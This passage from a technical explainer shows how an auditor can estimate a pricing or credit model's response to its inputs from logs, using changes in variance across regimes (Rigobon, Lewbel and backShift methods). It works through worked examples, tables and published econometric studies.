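Since *x* = ⅔(*v* − ε) and *v* is unrelated to ε, the last term equals −⅔ Var(ε), which is −0.667 in the calm season. It is still −0.667 in the turbulent one, because the variance of ε has not changed. Subtracting one season from the other therefore removes it:

β = change in Cov(*x*, *d*) / change in Var(*x*) = 0.667 / 1.333 = 0.5

The result can be shown on a graph with enquiries on the horizontal axis and rents on the vertical. The model's rule is a line with a slope of 0.5, which shifts when the hidden inputs change. The tenants' equation, rewritten as *d* = −*x* + *v*, is a line with a slope of −1, which shifts when outside demand changes. Each week's record is the point where the two lines cross. When demand changes and the hidden inputs do not, this point moves along the model's line. In the calm season the two lines shift equally often, and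 the points form a cloud that matches neither line. In the turbulent season demand changes much more, so the cloud stretches along the model's line.

A regression on the season with more variable demand is still misleading by itself. Its slope is 0.2 because the hidden inputs continue to shift the model's line. Even if the variance of demand rose to 100, a regression on that season alone would give 0.485. Subtracting the calm season removes the hidden inputs' contribution, so a fourfold increase in variance is enough for an exact answer.

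Changes in variance take more data to measure than changes in averages. With 50 weeks in each season, the estimated variance ratio in this example would typically be off by about 0.2, about twice the error of the ratio of averages. The auditor would need about four and a half times as many weeks to estimate the variance ratio as precisely as the ratio of averages.

### Hidden and mismeasured inputs without feedback

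The same subtraction works in two of the earlier examples, where decisions did not affect inputs. In one of them, the model responded only to competitors' rents, which the logs omitted, and regression wrongly gave enquiries a coefficient of 0.3. If the variance of enquiries rises from 1 to 4 for reasons unrelated to competitors, the covariance between enquiries and the model's rents stays at 0.3. The change in covariance divided by the change in variance is therefore zero, which is correct for an input the model ignores.

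In the other example, the log recorded the true signal plus an unrelated error of variance 1, and regression gave 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the variance of the true signal rises from 1 to 4, the variance of the logged value rises from 2 to 5 and its covariance with the decision rises from 0.5 to 2. Dividing the increase in covariance, 1.5, by the increase in variance, 3, gives the correct value of 0.5. In a real log, however, the size of the errors may also change. For example, a signal that arrives an hour late has larger errors when the signal changes faster.

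*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) proves a general version of these results for linear systems, with or without feedback. It uses the averages of the raw products *x*² and *xd* in place of the variance and covariance, so one formula covers shifts in both the average and the variance. The result also holds when the hidden inputs are related to the logged input's other causes, as long as the covariance between them is the same in every regime.

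### What Rigobon and Sack found in financial markets

Central banks set interest rates partly in response to financial markets, and markets respond to interest rates, forming a loop like the one between rents and enquiries. In *Measuring the Reaction of Monetary Policy to the Stock Market*, Rigobon and Sack (2001) asked how strongly the US Federal Reserve responds to share prices, which is close to an auditor's question. Using periods in which the variance of stock returns differed, they estimated that a 5 per cent rise in the S&P 500 index increases the likelihood of a quarter-point rate rise by about a half. They could not test this directly, but considered it reasonable because it roughly matched what they would expect from estimates of how share prices affect total demand in the economy.

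Rigobon and Sack (2002), in *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Asset Prices*, reversed the question and estimated how share prices respond to interest rates. They compared days when the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee met, or its chairman gave scheduled testimony to Congress, with the days just before. News about interest rates should vary more on the policy days, while other news should arrive at about its usual rate. Their data from 1994 to 2001 included 73 usable policy days.

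On policy days the standard deviation of the short-term interest rate was 5.26 hundredths of a percentage point, compared with 2.62 on the days before. Its covariance with the S&P 500 moved from −0.20 to −1.60. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in the rate's variance implies that share prices fall by about 7 per cent when the short-term rate unexpectedly rises by a full percentage point. An ordinary regression on the policy days alone, the usual method in that literature, gave a fall of 6.2 per cent. The gap was larger for the Nasdaq index, where the two methods gave falls of 11.0 and 7.4 per cent respectively. Rigobon and Sack explain that good economic news raises both share prices and interest rates, and some of it arrives on policy days, which hides part of the negative response in the regression.

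The gaps are uncertain. The standard error of the S&P estimate was 2.9 percentage points, and a joint test on four share indexes gave a probability of 0.063 that differences this large would arise by chance if the ordinary regression were sound. A similar test on government bond yields gave 0.049. The study therefore offers moderate evidence that regression on the turbulent days alone is biased in the expected direction.

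### A second ratio as a check

If only the variance of demand changes, the auditor has six figures and five unknowns, because the variance of ε is the same in both seasons. The spare figure provides a test. Write *k* for the change in the variance of *x*. Then the covariance must change by β*k* and the variance of *d* by β²*k*, so there are two ways to calculate β:

β = change in Cov(*x*, *d*) / change in Var(*x*)

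β = change in Var(*d*) / change in Cov(*x*, *d*)

In the rent example, the second calculation is 0.333 / 0.667, which is again 0.5. Rigobon and Sack used a version of this comparison and found no significant disagreement for shares or bonds, but their standard errors were so wide that only a large disagreement would have been significant.

Once the auditor knows β, they can subtract 0.5*x* from *d* to get ε for every week, the combined effect of all the inputs that the model used but the logs omitted. If ε rises and falls with a published index of competitors' rents, that index is a good candidate for one of the hidden inputs. The auditor can also measure the tenants' response by dividing the covariance of ε with *x* by the covariance of ε with *d*. This gives −1, the feedback coefficient, provided that the hidden inputs are unrelated to outside demand.

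### When both variances change

A turbulent season will often affect the hidden inputs as well. In the third row of the table, the variance of demand rises from 1 to 4 and that of the hidden inputs from 1 to 2. The covariance of *x* and *d* then rises by 0.222 and the variance of *x* by 1.778, so the simple ratio is 0.125, a quarter of the true coefficient. Lewis gives a formula for this error, which in the notation used here is

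simple ratio = (β Δ*V* + ϑ Δ*E*) / (Δ*V* + ϑ² Δ*E*)

where Δ*V* and Δ*E* are the changes in the variances of *v* and ε. Putting in 3 and 1 gives (1.5 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.125. The second ratio gives 3.5, so an auditor who calculated both would know that something was wrong.

The full set of six equations still has the right answer in it. Since ε = *d* − β*x* and *v* = *x* − ϑ*d*, and the two are unrelated, their covariance must be zero in each season. Multiplying out gives one condition per season:

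(1 + βϑ) Cov(*x*, *d*) − ϑ Var(*d*) − β Var(*x*) = 0

In the turbulent season the covariance of *x* and *d* is 0, so the condition reduces to 1.333ϑ + 2.667β = 0, or ϑ = −2β. Putting this into the condition for the calm season leaves

2β² + β − 1 = 0

which factors into (2β − 1)(β + 1) = 0. Either β is 0.5 and ϑ is −1, or β is −1 and ϑ is 2.

### Choosing between the two solutions

The unwanted solution is the original system with its equations swapped. The tenants' equation, *x* = −*d* + *v*, can be rearranged as *d* = −*x* + *v*, and the model's rule, *d* = 0.5*x* + ε, as *x* = 2*d* − 2ε. Someone who mistook the tenants' behaviour for the model's rule would therefore report that the model cuts rents by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in enquiries, and that enquiries rise by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in rents. This description and the correct one produce the same variances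 and covariances in both seasons. More data of the same kind, or even a third season, would not help, because Milunovich proves that variances and covariances never determine which disturbance belongs to which equation.

The auditor needs outside knowledge, though only a little in the rent example. Higher rents do not make tenants enquire more, so ϑ cannot be 2.

The signs of the coefficients do not always show which equation is which. For example, a recommendation model might show a video more often when it gets more clicks, with a coefficient of 0.5, while showing it more often brings in more clicks, with a coefficient of 0.8. Swapping the equations gives coefficients of 1.25 and 2, which are also positive. Here the auditor might know which side's variance grew more. Lewis adopts a common rule of this kind, which takes the disturbance of interest to be the one whose variance grew by the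 largest factor. In the rent example, the factors are 4 and 2. An auditor who is confident that the season affected outside demand more than the hidden inputs can assign the 4 to demand and obtain β = 0.5.

Stability may also rule out one of the two solutions. Swapping the equations turns the product βϑ into its reciprocal, so if its absolute value is below 1 in one solution, it is above 1 in the other. For rents, the products are −0.5 and −2. If rents and enquiries adjust to each other in small rounds within the week, and each round is weaker than the last, only the solution with −0.5 is possible. This argument depends on knowing that the adjustment works that way.

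*Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (Bacchiocchi, Bastianin and colleagues, 2024) calls identification through variances "purely statistical", and says that its results have a causal meaning only if they look credible on other grounds. Lewis's survey *Identification Based on Higher Moments in Macroeconometrics* (2025) also lists the interpretation of the recovered disturbances among the main issues for users of such methods. An auditor is somewhat better placed than a macroeconomist here, since a firm's marketing material may say that its software raises rents when demand is strong. But an auditor who uses that statement to choose the solution can't then present the positive sign as a finding, only the size of the effect, which is estimated from the records.

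The simple ratio depends on the same choice, though less visibly. It gives 0.5 because the auditor assumed that demand was the disturbance whose variance changed. If only the hidden inputs had become more variable, both this ratio and the second one would be −1, the slope of the tenants' line, so the check would pass.

### The solution as an eigenvalue problem

With more than two variables, solving the equations by hand is impractical, so econometricians use a shortcut from linear algebra. They take mixtures of the variables, such as *d* − 0.5*x* or *d* + *x*, and calculate how many times larger each mixture's variance is in the turbulent season than in the calm one. When the two disturbances' variances grow by factors of 2 and 4, every mixture's variance grows by a factor from 2 to 4. Apart from constant multiples, which have the same growth factor, only ε (*d* − 0.5*x*) has a variance that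 grows by exactly 2, and only *v* (*d* + *x*) has one that grows by exactly 4. The auditor can therefore find the model's rule by looking for the mixtures whose variance grows the least and the most.

In symbols, let Ω₁ and Ω₂ be the tables of variances and covariances, or covariance matrices, for the calm and turbulent seasons. The extreme mixtures are the vectors *a* that satisfy

Ω₂*a* = λΩ₁*a*

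and each λ (lambda) is the factor by which that mixture's variance grew. Mathematicians call the vectors generalised eigenvectors and the factors eigenvalues, and standard software finds them at once. For the rent example the eigenvalues solve λ² − 6λ + 8 = 0, which gives 2 and 4. The eigenvector for 2 puts a weight of −0.5 on *x* and 1 on *d*, and reversing the sign of the weight on *x* gives β. Milunovich shows that this procedure contains Rigobon's two-regime solution as a special case.

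The eigenvalue form also shows that the method works only if the two disturbances' variances grow by different factors. If both grow fourfold, as in the last row of the table, every mixture also grows fourfold, so growth can't distinguish one mixture from another. The turbulent season's equation is then the calm season's equation multiplied by 4. There are still six figures for six unknowns, but three of the figures repeat information in the others. If the factors are close but not equal, the answer is unique in principle, but small errors in the data can change it a lot.

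### More than two disturbances

An auditor who logs two inputs and a decision has three disturbances to separate, and the variances of some may grow by the same factor. Milunovich proves that the auditor can recover a disturbance's equation if no other disturbance's variance changes in the same proportion, even if all the others change together. This is encouraging for audits, because the auditor wants only the equation that describes the model. It would be enough if every outside influence became three times as variable for a season while the variance of the hidden inputs stayed the same.

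Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be determined in this setting. Milunovich gives an example with three variables and two regimes in which only one disturbance changes its variance. The two regimes provide twelve variances and covariances for ten unknowns, but only nine of the twelve are independent, and the two unchanged disturbances cannot be separated from each other.

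In the same paper, Milunovich simulated solvable and unsolvable cases with four variables and two regimes, and measured the angle between the estimated and true coefficients of two equations. An angle of zero means that the estimated coefficients are in exactly the right proportions. In the solvable case, the two disturbances' variances grew by factors of 3 and 1.4, and the typical angle fell from 32 degrees with 250 observations to 16 with 1,000 and 7 with 4,000. In the unsolvable case, both variances grew by a factor of 3, and the angle fell from 25 degrees to 19 and then stayed near 18. The unsolvable case therefore had the smaller error at 250 observations, and an auditor with a short log could not tell from the estimates alone which case applied.

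Real data can fall between these extremes. Milunovich reports that Bacchiocchi and colleagues studied an October 1987 break in oil market volatility and could isolate only one of three disturbances, because the other two might have changed in the same proportion. Their remedy is to add facts from outside the data, such as a coefficient known to be zero. An auditor could similarly use reliable documentation that the model does not read a particular input.

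### What the assumptions mean in an audit

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian, in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, object that economists sometimes use these methods to get causal answers without defending any assumptions about the economy. The methods replace those assumptions with stronger ones about the disturbances, which must be unrelated to each other within every regime, not just on average over the whole period. The full list of assumptions for the rent audit follows.

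- The model's rule is the same in both seasons. The operator has not retrained it, changed its settings or let staff override it more often. A complete changelog can establish this, whereas an economist can only argue that people's behaviour was stable.
- Tenants react to rents in the same way in both seasons. No changelog covers this, and it may well be false. People who need a home before term starts may be less put off by a high rent.
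- The model responds linearly. A 20 per cent rise in enquiries has twenty times the effect of a 1 per cent rise. Turbulent seasons contain more extreme weeks, so a cap on rent increases, for example, would matter more in them.
- The hidden inputs are unrelated to outside demand. Competitors' rents would break this assumption. The simple ratio tolerates a covariance that stays constant, but the full equations do not.
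- For the simple ratio, the hidden inputs are equally variable in both seasons. For the full equations, their variance may change, but not by the same factor as that of demand.
- The auditor has put each week in the right season, and has removed any effect of earlier weeks on the current one. Rigobon and Sack found that allowing for such effects made little difference to their results, but a pricing model that adjusts rents gradually may be another matter.

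The rent example can show how serious some of these failures would be. In the first four rows below, the variance of demand rises from 1 to 4, as before, and one assumption fails. In the last row, demand stays the same and the hidden inputs change instead.

| What goes wrong | Simple ratio (truth 0.5) | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Operator raises β from 0.5 to 0.7 between seasons | 1.00 | 0.55 |
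| Variance of hidden inputs rises from 1 to 2 | 0.125 | 3.5 |
| Tenants become half as sensitive to rents | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Hidden inputs have a correlation of 0.3 with demand in both seasons | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Variance of hidden inputs rises from 1 to 4 and demand does not change | −1 | −1 |

When the operator changes the model, the simple ratio gives a coefficient that the model had in neither season. The two ratios disagree widely in that case, as they do when the hidden inputs become more variable. Comparing the ratios is of little use for detecting a change in tenants' behaviour or a correlation between hidden inputs and demand. In those rows the ratios differ by 0.05 or less, which sampling error would hide, and both are roughly a quarter to a third too high.

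With a third season, the auditor can test the full equations, which isn't possible with two, because the third adds three figures and only two unknowns. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest checking whether the eigenvectors remain constant as the variances change. In the rent audit, pairing the calm season with each of two turbulent ones should give the same β. But if tenants are less sensitive to rents in every busy season, the two estimates could agree and still be wrong, so the auditor would want evidence about tenants' sensitivity from elsewhere, such as nearby buildings where landlords set the rents by hand.

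## Using a measured predictor of variance when regimes are not labelled

An auditor needs to know which weeks were calm and which were turbulent to compare the two. Often nobody has labelled the weeks, but the log contains a variable that predicts how much an input varies. For example, incomes vary more in some districts than in others, and enquiries about flats vary more in towns with a large university. Lewbel's *Using Heteroskedasticity to Identify and Estimate Mismeasured and Endogenous Regressor Models* (working paper 2003, journal version 2012) showed how to construct an instrument from such a variable.

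### Building the instrument

Let *x* be the input, *d* the decision and *w* the other variables in the log. Then

*d* = β*x* + δ*w* + ε

*x* = α*w* + *u*

where ε is again the effect of the hidden inputs, and *u* is the part of the input that *w* does not predict. If a hidden input is related to *x*, then *u* and ε are correlated and ordinary regression gives the wrong β. Baum and Lewbel (2019), in *Advice on using heteroskedasticity-based identification*, set out the procedure for researchers who want to apply it:

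1. Regress *x* on *w* and keep the residual *u*.
2. Choose a variable *Z* from *w* that predicts how large the residuals are, and subtract its mean.
3. Multiply the two to get *q* = (*Z* − mean of *Z*) × *u*.
4. Use *q* as an instrument for *x*. With *w* held fixed, this means dividing the covariance of *q* and *d* by the covariance of *q* and *x*.

The reason it works is clearest from one line of algebra. Once *w* has been taken out of the decision, what remains is β*u* + ε, so

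Cov(*Z*, *ud*) = β Cov(*Z*, *u*²) + Cov(*Z*, *u*ε)

The auditor can calculate the covariance on the left and the one that multiplies β. Their ratio equals β under two conditions:

- **Validity:** Cov(*Z*, *u*ε) = 0. *Z* must be unrelated to the product of the two error terms. In other words, the hidden link between input and decision must be as strong where *Z* is high as where it is low.
- **Strength:** Cov(*Z*, *u*²) ≠ 0. *Z* must predict the squared residual, so that the input varies more at some values of *Z* than at others.

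Unlike an ordinary instrument, *Z* can itself be an input that the model uses, because it stays in the regression as a control.

### A loan model with noisy income records

Suppose a model that sets credit limits adds €5,000 for every extra €10,000 of annual income, so β is 0.5. Before handing over the log, the bank adds random noise to the incomes to protect its customers. Zaccour and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of anonymisation can greatly increase the error rates of audits that use individual records.

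Half the applicants live in a mill town where most people earn similar amounts, and half live in a city where incomes differ more. In units of €10,000, true income has a variance of 1 in the town and 3 in the city, and the noise has a variance of 1 in both. Recorded income then has a variance of 2 in the town and 4 in the city, and its covariance with the credit limit is 0.5 in the town and 1.5 in the city. Regression gives a coefficient of 0.25 in the town and 0.375 in the city, both too low.

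To apply Lewbel's method, the auditor subtracts each region's average from the recorded incomes to get *u*. *Z* is 1 in the city and 0 in the town, with a mean of 0.5, so the instrument *q* is 0.5*u* for city applicants and −0.5*u* for town applicants. The covariance of *q* with the credit limit is 0.25, and its covariance with recorded income is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the correct coefficient, 0.5. When *Z* has only two values, this is the same as dividing the difference in covariance between the regions (1) by the difference in variance (2).

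*Z* can also be a number, such as the share of self-employed workers in the applicant's district, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a cutoff between low-variance and high-variance districts. If the variance of true income rises linearly by 2 as that share goes from 0 to 1, then Cov(*Z*, *u*²) is twice the variance of *Z*, Cov(*Z*, *ud*) equals the variance of *Z*, and the ratio is again 0.5.

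An auditor should still ask the bank how much noise it added, because subtracting a known noise variance of 1 from the recorded variance corrects the regression without any *Z*.

### What would make region invalid

The table shows the loan audit's results under different conditions. The true coefficient is 0.5 in every row except the last. "Savings" is an input that the model uses but the log omits.

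| Situation | Regression, town | Regression, city | Constructed instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, equal in both regions | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Savings add 0.2 to the covariance in both regions | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| Savings add 0.2 in the town and 0.6 in the city | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.7 |
| Noise variance is 1 in the town and 3 in the city | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model's coefficient is 0.5 in the town and 0.6 in the city | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

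A hidden input does no harm if its link with income is the same in both regions. But a city with more unequal incomes probably has more unequal savings too, which would likely make the link stronger there. If recording errors grow in proportion to true incomes, the method corrects nothing. Privacy noise of a fixed size avoids this problem. Self-reported income may still have it, because people with irregular earnings are more likely to misstate them and may be more common in the city.

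Chau (2015) explains in *Identification through Heteroscedasticity* why age can fail as *Z*, even though incomes spread out as people get older. If the log contains one year's income but the decision depends on long-run income, the gap between the two acts as a recording error, and the variance of that error also changes over a working life.

Chau also simulated a case in which the true effect was zero and *Z* changed the variance of the whole residual, including the part it shares with the hidden cause. Over 5,000 simulated datasets of 500 records each, the median estimate was 0.445 with ordinary regression and 0.225 with the constructed instrument, so the method removed only about half the bias. The usual statistic for instrument strength passed its conventional threshold in 99.9 per cent of the datasets. A standard test of validity, which checks whether several instruments give the same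 answer, detected a problem in 4.5 per cent, about as often as it would if the instruments were valid. The test usually missed the bias because it was similar across the instruments, so they gave similar estimates.

As another partial check, Baum and Lewbel suggest testing whether *Z* predicts the squared error in the decision equation. If it does not, the shared hidden cause probably has the same variance at every value of *Z*. If it does, the auditor learns little, because the change in variance may come from hidden inputs that are unrelated to income and therefore harmless. They advise using an ordinary instrument whenever one is available, and using the constructed instrument as a check on it.

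The constructed instruments can also be weak in practice. Lewbel illustrated the method with British household data, estimating how total spending affects the share spent on food. Total spending is mismeasured because households buy some things rarely. When Chau repeated the analysis on 854 households, the constructed instruments alone did not give a statistically significant estimate, and a test gave no clear evidence that the observed variables predicted the variance of spending.

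Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether an applicant has ever defaulted, are harder to handle. Their variance depends entirely on how common "yes" is, so *Z* cannot change the variance of one part of the input without affecting the rest. Chau concluded that researchers should not use the method for them. Lewbel (2016), in *Identification and Estimation Using Heteroscedasticity Without Instruments*, proved that the conditions can hold for a yes-or-no input, but only under a strong restriction on the hidden causes. Lewbel could suggest no obvious behaviour that would produce this restriction, so Chau's advice is safer for an audit.

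### Mismeasured remittances in the Philippines

An IMF working paper combines Lewbel's method and the comparison of regimes in one framework. *Robust Inference Via Heteroskedasticity in Linear Models* (Akbal and Dovi, 2026) extends the method to data in which each period may depend on earlier ones, and adds a test that remains reliable when *Z* predicts the variance only weakly.

One of Akbal and Dovi's applications has the same structure as the loan example. They estimated how remittances affect the growth of household consumption in the Philippines, where remittances make up about 9 per cent of the economy. Official figures miss some of the money that migrants send home through informal channels. For *Z* they used the unemployment rate of foreign-born workers in the United States, the largest source of remittances, arguing that migrants' earnings and remittances vary more when the job market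 is unusually good or bad. Ordinary regression showed no clear effect on consumption, but the estimate from the constructed instrument was significantly positive, a difference that recording errors would produce.

The result depends on the recording errors being uncorrelated with US unemployment and on their variance staying the same as unemployment changes. Akbal and Dovi consider the first condition plausible, but the second would fail if migrants switch to informal channels when jobs are scarce.

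### Labelled seasons as a special case

Akbal and Dovi write *y* for the outcome and *Y* for the input. In an audit, the outcome is the model's decision, *d*, and the input is *x*, so their ϑ is the effect of the decision on the input, as in the rent example.

The recipe reduces to Rigobon's method for two regimes if *Z* is the season label, 0 for calm and 1 for turbulent, and the regression in the first step removes the decision's error, ε, from the input instead of removing *w*. The auditor can't observe ε, but can calculate what it would be for any proposed value of β, as *d* − β*x*. The auditor therefore tries a value of β, calculates the implied ε, regresses *x* on it, and checks whether *Z* is related to the product of the residual and ε. With two seasons, this is equivalent to checking whether the slope of *x* on the implied ε is the same in both.

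In the rent example, the variance of outside demand rose from 1 to 4 during the turbulent season, and the variance of the hidden inputs rose from 1 to 2.

| Proposed β | Slope of *x* on implied ε, calm | Same slope, turbulent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Reject |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.67 | Keep |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Keep |

The value −1 survives because it describes the tenants' equation, so the auditor still needs outside knowledge to discard it.

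For this case, Akbal and Dovi's strength condition is that the variance of outside demand differs between the seasons. That isn't sufficient, because the method still fails if both variances grow by the same factor.

The same procedure works when *Z* is a continuous measure of turbulence. In Milunovich's example of a market, the variances of the demand and supply disturbances depend on an observed variable *z*: the demand variance is 1 + 3*z* and the supply variance is 1 + *z*. The demand variance grows faster with *z* than the supply variance does, so the data identify both curves.

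A log without any suitable *Z* may still be usable. Akbal and Dovi show that the squared value of the implied ε can serve as *Z* if outside demand varies more when the hidden inputs are far from their average, and if average outside demand does not depend on the hidden inputs. They used a similar approach to estimate how a fall in a country's currency affects inflation, running one specification for many countries without dating any country's crises. The largest effects were in emerging and developing economies. For most advanced economies, and for countries that had pegged their currencies to the dollar, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. These results fit the conventional view, but that is only a weak test of the method. An auditor with logs from hundreds of landlords could screen them the same way.

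### Hidden causes when decisions do not feed back

The full two-regime method assumes that hidden inputs are unrelated to outside demand, which is hard to believe if the model reads competitors' rents. Akbal and Dovi show how to relax this. They regress the input on the season label alone and allow *u* and ε to be correlated, provided that their covariance is the same in both seasons. What remains of the validity condition is

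ϑ / (1 − βϑ) × (change in the variance of ε between seasons) = 0

This holds if the hidden inputs are equally variable in both seasons, or if ϑ is zero, meaning that decisions do not affect the input within the same period. Without that feedback, it holds however much more variable the hidden inputs become. In the rent example, a rise in their variance from 1 to 2 reduced the simple ratio from 0.5 to 0.125. If tenants had not reacted to rents, the ratio would have stayed at 0.5.

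The condition is easiest to assess by splitting each error into a part that affects both enquiries and the hidden inputs, such as the general state of the rental market, and a part that affects only one of them. The turbulent season must make the enquiries-only part more variable without changing the variability of the shared part. A conference that fills the town's hotels might do this, but a housing boom would not, because it also affects competitors' rents.

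This may be the paper's most useful result for an auditor, because the order of events can often rule out feedback. An applicant states an income before the loan model sets a limit, so the limit cannot change that statement. There are exceptions, such as when a rejected applicant reapplies with a higher income, but an auditor can check the log for repeat applications.

### Arguing from a pricing rule in Sierra Leone

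Akbal and Dovi used this result to study how fuel prices (the input) affect inflation (the outcome) in Sierra Leone. The country's petroleum regulator sets maximum pump prices each month by a published formula that combines the cost of imported fuel, taxes, distribution margins and the exchange rate. The formula does not include that month's inflation, so Akbal and Dovi argue that there is no feedback and ϑ is zero. They accept that hidden causes, such as a weaker currency, can raise fuel prices and inflation together. They assume only that this link is no stronger when world oil prices are volatile.

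Their estimates were similar to those from ordinary regression, with some evidence that regression understates the effect. They suggest that the government may tighten economic policy after a jump in world fuel prices, which would hold inflation down and hide part of the effect.

One weakness in the argument is that Akbal and Dovi sorted months into low and high volatility by the level of the regulated fuel price itself, counting a month as low if the price was half a standard deviation below its mean. The method assumes that hidden causes have the same average in both groups, but any hidden cause that raises both fuel prices and inflation would make a month more likely to count as high.

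The government also did not always follow the formula. The IMF's *Sierra Leone First and Second Reviews Under the Extended Credit Facility Arrangement* (2026) records that the authorities failed to meet a standing commitment to set fuel prices in line with it. If officials held pump prices down because inflation was high, then inflation affected fuel prices in a way that following the formula would have ruled out.

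The known rule in this study governs the input, whereas an auditor is trying to discover the rule behind the decision. The equivalent in an audit would be documentation of how an input is produced. A pricing model might use a rent index that a statistics office calculates from last month's leases, which would rule out feedback from the model's prices to the index within the month. As in Sierra Leone, the auditor would need evidence that the office follows its published method.

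### Two-way effects in large logs

If decisions and inputs affect each other and many observed variables influence both, the auditor has to model how those variables change the averages and the variances. *Estimating Bidirectional Causal Effects with Large Scale Online Kernel Learning* (Tanaka, 2025) presents a method that models these influences with flexible curves and updates its estimates as each record arrives. The method still assumes that the input and the decision affect each other linearly, which Tanaka names as a limitation. It also assumes that the two error terms are uncorrelated given the observed variables, so it does not allow for the kind of hidden link that Akbal and Dovi permit.

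Tanaka tested the method only on simulated data, with 5,000 or 20,000 records, 100 or 1,000 observed variables, and true effects of −0.5 and 1. For the effect of −0.5, the typical error was about 0.18 in every setting. A flexible regression that ignored the two-way relationship had typical errors of 0.29 to 0.35 with 5,000 records and 0.72 to 0.79 with 20,000. The new method took less than five seconds on the largest datasets.

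The new method's error did not fall when the number of records quadrupled, although it should have roughly halved. For the other effect, the error rose from about 0.18 to between 0.21 and 0.31. The algorithm may stop before it reaches the best estimate, in which case its accuracy would depend partly on its starting values. An auditor could check this by running the algorithm from several starting values on the same log.

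## Several inputs with hidden causes: differences between covariance matrices

A deployed model usually reads many inputs, and whatever moves those inputs may also move the hidden ones. The full two-regime solution fails here because it assumes the hidden inputs are unrelated to outside demand. Suppose the two have a covariance of 0.3 in every season in the rent example, perhaps because competitors' rents follow demand. If the variance of demand rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the hidden inputs rises from 1 to 2, the two-regime equations give a response coefficient of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

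*BACKSHIFT* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) shows how to avoid this error with three regimes, no matter how many variables the log contains. The auditor does not need to know what changed between the regimes.

### One equation for every variable

backShift treats the decision and the inputs alike. Put them all in one list, **x**, and write

**x** = **Bx** + **c** + **e**

**B** is a table of coefficients with one row for each variable. The decision's row holds the response coefficients, and each input's row holds the effects of the decision and the other inputs on that input. In the rent example, the row for *d* contains 0.5 and the row for *x* contains −1. The background, **e**, includes the influence of hidden causes. The outside disturbance, **c**, is the extra variation that a particular regime adds to each variable.

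The method makes these assumptions:

- **B** and the distribution of the background are the same in every regime. Parts of the background may be correlated, so a hidden cause can affect several variables at once.
- The disturbances are unrelated to the background.
- Within a regime, disturbances to different variables are unrelated to each other.
- Feedback is not too strong, in a sense explained below.

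### Why subtraction removes the hidden causes

Moving **Bx** to the left gives (**I** − **B**)**x** = **c** + **e**, where **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The decision's row now reads *d* − 0.5*x*. Taking covariances of both sides in regime *j* gives

(**I** − **B**) **Σ**ⱼ (**I** − **B**)ᵀ = **C**ⱼ + **E**

Here **Σ**ⱼ is the covariance matrix of the logged variables, **C**ⱼ that of the disturbances and **E** that of the background. The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. **E** is the same in every regime, so subtracting one regime's covariance matrix from another's removes it and leaves only the change in **C**. The off-diagonal entries of that change are zero because the disturbances are unrelated to each other. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that the subtraction works even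 when hidden causes give **E** nonzero off-diagonal entries.

For the rent example, take a calm season and two turbulent ones, with the covariance of 0.3 present in all three.

| Change from the calm season | Var(*x*) | Cov(*x*, *d*) | Var(*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season A: variance of demand up by 3, of hidden inputs by 1 | 1.778 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| Season B: variance of demand up by 1, of hidden inputs by 3 | 1.778 | −1.111 | 1.444 |

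These changes would be the same if the covariance were zero. In each season, the covariance between *d* − β*x* and *x* − ϑ*d* must not have changed, which gives two equations:

0.222(1 + βϑ) − 0.778ϑ − 1.778β = 0

−1.111(1 + βϑ) − 1.444ϑ − 1.778β = 0

Their solutions are β = 0.5 with ϑ = −1, which is correct, and β = −1 with ϑ = 2, which is the same system with its equations swapped.

With more variables, backShift uses joint diagonalisation, which searches for one matrix that makes the off-diagonal entries of every difference zero. Sampling error prevents an exact solution, so it minimises the sum of their squares instead. It then scales the rows of the matrix and subtracts the result from **I** to get **B**. The published version compares each regime with the average of the others, so the auditor doesn't have to pick a calm regime.

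### Why backShift needs three regimes

With two regimes, Rigobon's method uses six distinct covariance-matrix entries to solve for six unknowns. Allowing the background terms to be correlated adds a seventh unknown. A third regime adds three entries but only two unknowns, bringing both totals to nine.

Larger systems also need at least three regimes. With *p* variables, **B** has *p*(*p* − 1) unknown coefficients, and each difference between regimes gives *p*(*p* − 1)/2 equations, one for each pair of variables. Solving for **B** therefore requires at least two differences, and so at least three regimes.

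The theorem in *BACKSHIFT* gives the exact condition. Write η*ⱼₖ* for the disturbance variance of variable *k* in regime *j*, minus its average in the other regimes. **B** is unique if and only if, for every pair of variables *k* and *l*, there are two regimes *i* and *j* such that

η*ᵢₖ* η*ⱼₗ* ≠ η*ᵢₗ* η*ⱼₖ*

This means that the changes in one variable's disturbance variance across the regimes may not be proportional to the changes in another's. In the table, demand's variance rises by 3 and then 1, while that of the hidden inputs rises by 1 and then 3, so the condition holds. It would fail if the increases were 3 and 6 for demand and 1 and 2 for the hidden inputs. It always fails with two regimes, because each variable's two values of η are then equal and opposite.

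Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove that three regimes are almost certain to be enough if the disturbance variances are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Real seasons may not meet this condition, since a strong housing market might increase several disturbances in the same proportion every year.

Three regimes also leave no spare equations for testing the assumptions. An auditor who wants to check whether one matrix fits all the differences should look for a fourth regime.

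### Using the strength of feedback to choose a solution

backShift chooses between the two solutions by extending the stability argument from the two-regime case to networks of any size. It assumes that the product of the coefficients around every feedback loop, ignoring the sign, is below 1. For rents, this keeps the true solution, whose product is 0.5, and rules out the swapped one, whose product is 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that at most one arrangement of the equations meets this condition. Ten equations have more than 3.6 million possible arrangements, but a standard algorithm finds the right one quickly. If none qualifies, the program issues a warning.

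An auditor can't verify the limit from the covariances. If the true product were 2, backShift would return the swapped equations, whose product is 0.5, without warning.

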